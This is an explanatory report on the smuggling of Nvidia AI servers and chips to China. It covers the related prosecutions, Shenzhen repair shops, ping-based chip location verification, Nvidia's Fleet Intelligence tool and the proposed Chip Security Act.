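Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often put the diversion at $2.5 billion, which is roughly what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. The true total could be anywhere between those two amounts.

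The group allegedly used thousands of dummy servers, or nonworking replicas, to pass inspections. Supermicro's auditors saw them in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect the same purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. Prosecutors also say Sun lied to the officer during the inspection. American officials could at least enter a warehouse in Southeast Asia, which they can't do in Shenzhen.

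AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not prove the case against the other two, Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

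Two other cases are similar. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* values the H100s and H200s that the group exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. In California, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

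| Case | Hardware | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two more people charged |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
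| California | More than $300 million of servers | One man indicted and arrested, October 2026 |

All four cases concern people who bought, sold or moved hardware, and none of the charges is for repairing it. Other governments can bring cases too. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company behind a large share of the diversion that Epoch AI counted, is a more disputed example. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he said he believed the company had not diverted chips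 to China.

At the same hearing Huang made a broader admission: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. But Huang gave no quantity and named no smuggler. His statement supports the general claim that smuggling happens, which the guilty pleas had already established, but not the specific claim about Megaspeed. What the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed is also in dispute. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters.

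In the California case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and neither required a license at the time. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can now question a buyer before the chips leave, but applicants can still lie, and the rule does nothing about chips already in China.

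### What an investigator could learn from a repair shop

Repair shops see smuggled chips after they arrive in China, which customs officers and prosecutors rarely do. An Nvidia data-center board has a printed serial number that Nvidia's software can also read electronically, so a technician who runs the usual diagnostics will often have the number on file, perhaps with the customer's name and a description of the fault.

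With the board's serial number, an investigator could ask Nvidia which server maker or distributor received it, then ask that company who bought it. If a GPU turned up in Shenzhen while records placed its server in a Southeast Asian warehouse, the serial number alone would show that the records were false. A number read electronically would be better evidence than one on a sticker, because stickers can be tampered with, as Sun allegedly did with a hair dryer. A few dozen numbers traced to the same buyer would be stronger evidence than one, because a single board could have changed hands several times after an honest first sale.

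Getting the numbers is the hard part. BIS can't demand a Shenzhen shop's files, and a shop that handed over its customers' details would soon lose those customers. An employee might leak the numbers, or a customer might post a photograph of a board. Journalists have sometimes had better access than officials. The owner of the Zhengzhou shop, for example, let Burke film his technicians at work. A chip's owner could also send it abroad for repair, for instance to Japan, where American investigators could ask the local authorities for help.

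Repairs can also make a chip harder to trace. The serial number belongs to the board, so when a shop moves a working processor to a donor board, the number probably leads to whoever bought the donor. Because chips tend to fail after years of use, many leads from repair shops would be old. If an H100 broke in 2025, its first buyer may have passed it on in 2023, and a shell company set up for that one purchase could have closed long ago.

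Until 2026, an H200 in mainland China was close to proof of smuggling, because BIS normally refused licenses to send it there. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case, so some H200s in China are now legal. Licensed shipments of Nvidia chips were still small that autumn, and an H200 already in need of repair probably arrived before them. But a shop can now say it thought a customer's H200 was licensed, which makes it harder to prove the knowledge that General Prohibition Ten requires. To rebut that claim, an investigator would need to compare the chip's serial number with the records of licensed sales.

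## What location checks could and could not do about these chips

Location verification is any method by which a chip, its owner or its maker shows where the chip is, or at least where it isn't. A serial number helps investigators only after someone has seen the board in China, but location verification would regularly check that exported chips are still where their buyers said they would be. Regular location checks might have exposed some past smuggling within weeks, though they can do very little about chips already in Shenzhen.

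### How a ping check works

The leading proposal times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It relies on trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
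2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. A signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance. A 5 ms round trip means the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Singapore, so a round trip between a Singapore server and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 25 ms.

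A slow response proves much less. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and slow signing all add time, so a chip in the building next door could take 30 ms to respond. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it can't find a hidden chip or show where one went after it stopped responding.

GPS would be more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but a site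 in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, would need a landmark server nearby.

The estimated cost of location checks is low. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. Together, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or roughly 1 to 5 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the actual cost could be lower.

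The accuracy figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that is more cautious than IAPS. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares pings with physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. It favors a central ping system, with inspectors following up on the leads. It considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. Without that record, nobody would know whether a chip that pings from Johor is supposed to be there.

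### What Nvidia's own tool covers

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. It announced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and described it as "an opt-in, customer-installed service" for data center operators. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, these include power use, temperature, utilization, memory errors and the numbered driver faults that a repair technician would also look up. The program can't change settings on the server, and its source code is public. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

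On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, but it gave no start date. The requirement seems to be aimed at customers like Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia cut off in 2025. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, all of whose owners agreed to install it.

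Its coverage is weakest for the chips that the Shenzhen shops repair:

| Generation | Chips | Supported by Fleet Intelligence | Signed integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest | Yes | Yes |

The signed check, which Nvidia calls attestation, confirms that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide for administrators, states that Hopper chips get the monitoring without attestation. This limit is in the product, not the hardware, since the H100 demonstration relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity. Without a signature, a quick reply from a server full of H100s is good evidence of the server's location but weaker evidence that a particular H100 is inside it.

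In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the tool helps detect and prevent smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require some form of location check. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

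Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version he offered in June for the House's annual defense bill, would set the Commerce Department these deadlines, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

- Within 210 days, it must tell Congress which security mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Within 270 days, it must publish draft rules.
- Within one year, it must require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion on advanced AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.
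- Within two years, and every year for three years after that, it must assess whether stronger mechanisms are worth adding. It may then make them compulsory.

A "mechanism" can be a ping, a periodic audit at the buyer's site, or a periodic statement from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, counts about four options in the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and notes that Commerce would choose among them. He objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The alleged relabeling of dummy servers before an inspection in the Supermicro case supports this objection.

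The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that it would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills. These are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

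Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass. But negotiators had not released the text by December 4, and it may differ from Huizenga's version. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it. In 2025, Congress dropped a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

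### Is it feasible, and is it a backdoor?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own people told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes him recalling their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." He also says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has a reason to remember the discussions that way.

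The two accounts are compatible. Timing a signed reply from one H100 clearly works, but nobody has shown that the method works for hundreds of thousands of chips in other people's data centers, with few enough false alarms for a small agency to follow up. Still, the claim that location checks are "infeasible" became harder to defend once Nvidia announced that it would require them from its overseas cloud customers.

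Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a cluster whose operator has ties to China. The first objection doesn't apply to the Act, which calls for reliable detection of diversion; an occasional audit would be enough. The second is right, because a location check can't show who is renting a chip. That problem is left to the November 2026 rule on remote access.

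CNAS and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, both support location checks. The Center's political arm, CAIS Action Fund, has campaigned for the Act and stresses that it mandates no specific technology and that data centers without an internet connection could use audits. Some supporters also stand to make money. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill, and GeoComply sells location-checking technology. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose the bill, since foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei.

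China objects to location checks. In 2025 its authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the bill, and Nvidia replied that the chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. When the three bills moved toward inclusion in the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

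The backdoor part of the complaint is weak because a ping check doesn't need a way to shut a chip down or read its data. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but this overstates Huizenga's text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or to meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. It doesn't change the department's other powers.

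The tracking part of the complaint is accurate. The same text would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. If Beijing told Chinese companies not to cooperate, the H200s they bought under license could also stop responding to location checks, and a lack of response from a chip in China would no longer suggest smuggling.

### What the repair trade implies

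For supporters of location checks, the repair shops illustrate the problem. The shops see a chip only after it breaks, and some of the H100s and A100s they received had run for years without anyone outside China knowing where they were. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export.

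A ping system could have shown much earlier which buyer's chips had gone missing. The Supermicro case best illustrates this, although nobody ran such checks there, so the conclusion is an inference. The servers allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025, but auditors did not see the dummy servers until August. Even with convincing stickers, a dummy has no working GPU and therefore no key to sign a challenge. Monthly pings would probably have raised an alarm by June.

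Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, and GPU failure rates give an idea of how often. An honest operator with 10,000 GPUs would lose about 27 a month to faults at Meta's recent rate of 3.2 percent a year. At the highest rate that Reuters heard, 50 percent a year, it would lose more than 400 a month. Thousands of chips disappearing within a few weeks would stand out at either rate, but a few dozen might not. Warranty returns could help tell faults from smuggling, since an honest buyer would normally send failed GPUs back to Nvidia, while a smuggler would have nothing to send.

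None of this helps with chips that are already in China. Fleet Intelligence works only if the owner installs it, and the owner of a smuggled H100 has good reason not to. The Act's wording covers transfers within a foreign country, so it could in principle apply to a sale between two Shenzhen dealers, but BIS has no way to make those dealers comply. If the Act becomes law at the end of 2026, the main rule could come as late as the end of 2027. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 280,000 chips would reach China during that year, although the recent crackdown has probably slowed the trade.

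The repair trade also weakens one of the few penalties available. Nvidia could refuse warranty service and support to any chip that fails a location check, as it already does for diverted systems. An honest buyer in Malaysia would then lose three years of free replacements, but the owner of a smuggled chip never had that coverage and can get the chip repaired in Shenzhen for a small fraction of the price of another one. A buyer outside China could also turn to an independent company like Ensei. Refusing service still hurts the operator of a large cluster, who needs more help than a repair shop can give.

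A stronger penalty would be to disable the chip, which the Act doesn't require. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, verified before the chip could connect. That would give owners a reason to answer location checks, but would also be much closer to the kill switch that China and Nvidia object to. It would probably apply only to new chips, since the owners of H100s in China have no reason to install an update that could lock them out.

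### Repair and tampering

The technicians who repair smuggled chips could also affect how well a location check resists tampering. The sources on location checks don't cover repaired chips, so what follows is inference from how repairs work.

Transformer cites James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that the secret key is inside the processor. Ordinary repairs, including board swaps, don't alter the processor's silicon, so the key stays with the processor. A signed reply would therefore still identify a chip after a board swap had changed its serial number, making it a better identifier than that number.

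A separate security part on the board would give much less protection, because repair shops remove and replace board components every day. Tamper-evident seals would have a similar weakness, since honest repairs break them too. The repair trade is therefore a reason to rely on keys inside the silicon and to assume that everything around it is replaceable. Huizenga's text fits this approach for now, since it does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The first checks would probably be software or firmware that uses keys already in the chips.

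Shenzhen's repair fees may later help the Commerce Department with the two-year review, which would have to estimate the cost of tampering with these chips at scale. The fees show that skilled work on an H100 board is cheap compared with the chip. Attacking the processor's key would take different skills and equipment, so the fees don't indicate what that would cost.

Lawful repairs would need their own rules. In Huizenga's version, an American company that vouches for its own chips must control their repair and disposal, and must do the repairs or directly supervise them. A company that had an independent workshop repair a faulty H100 unsupervised could lose the right to vouch for its fleet. The text also allows reasonable time to fix a broken security mechanism before it must be reported to BIS. Regulators would need to make a similar allowance for chips that come back from repair on a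 different board, or lawful repairs would set off false alarms.
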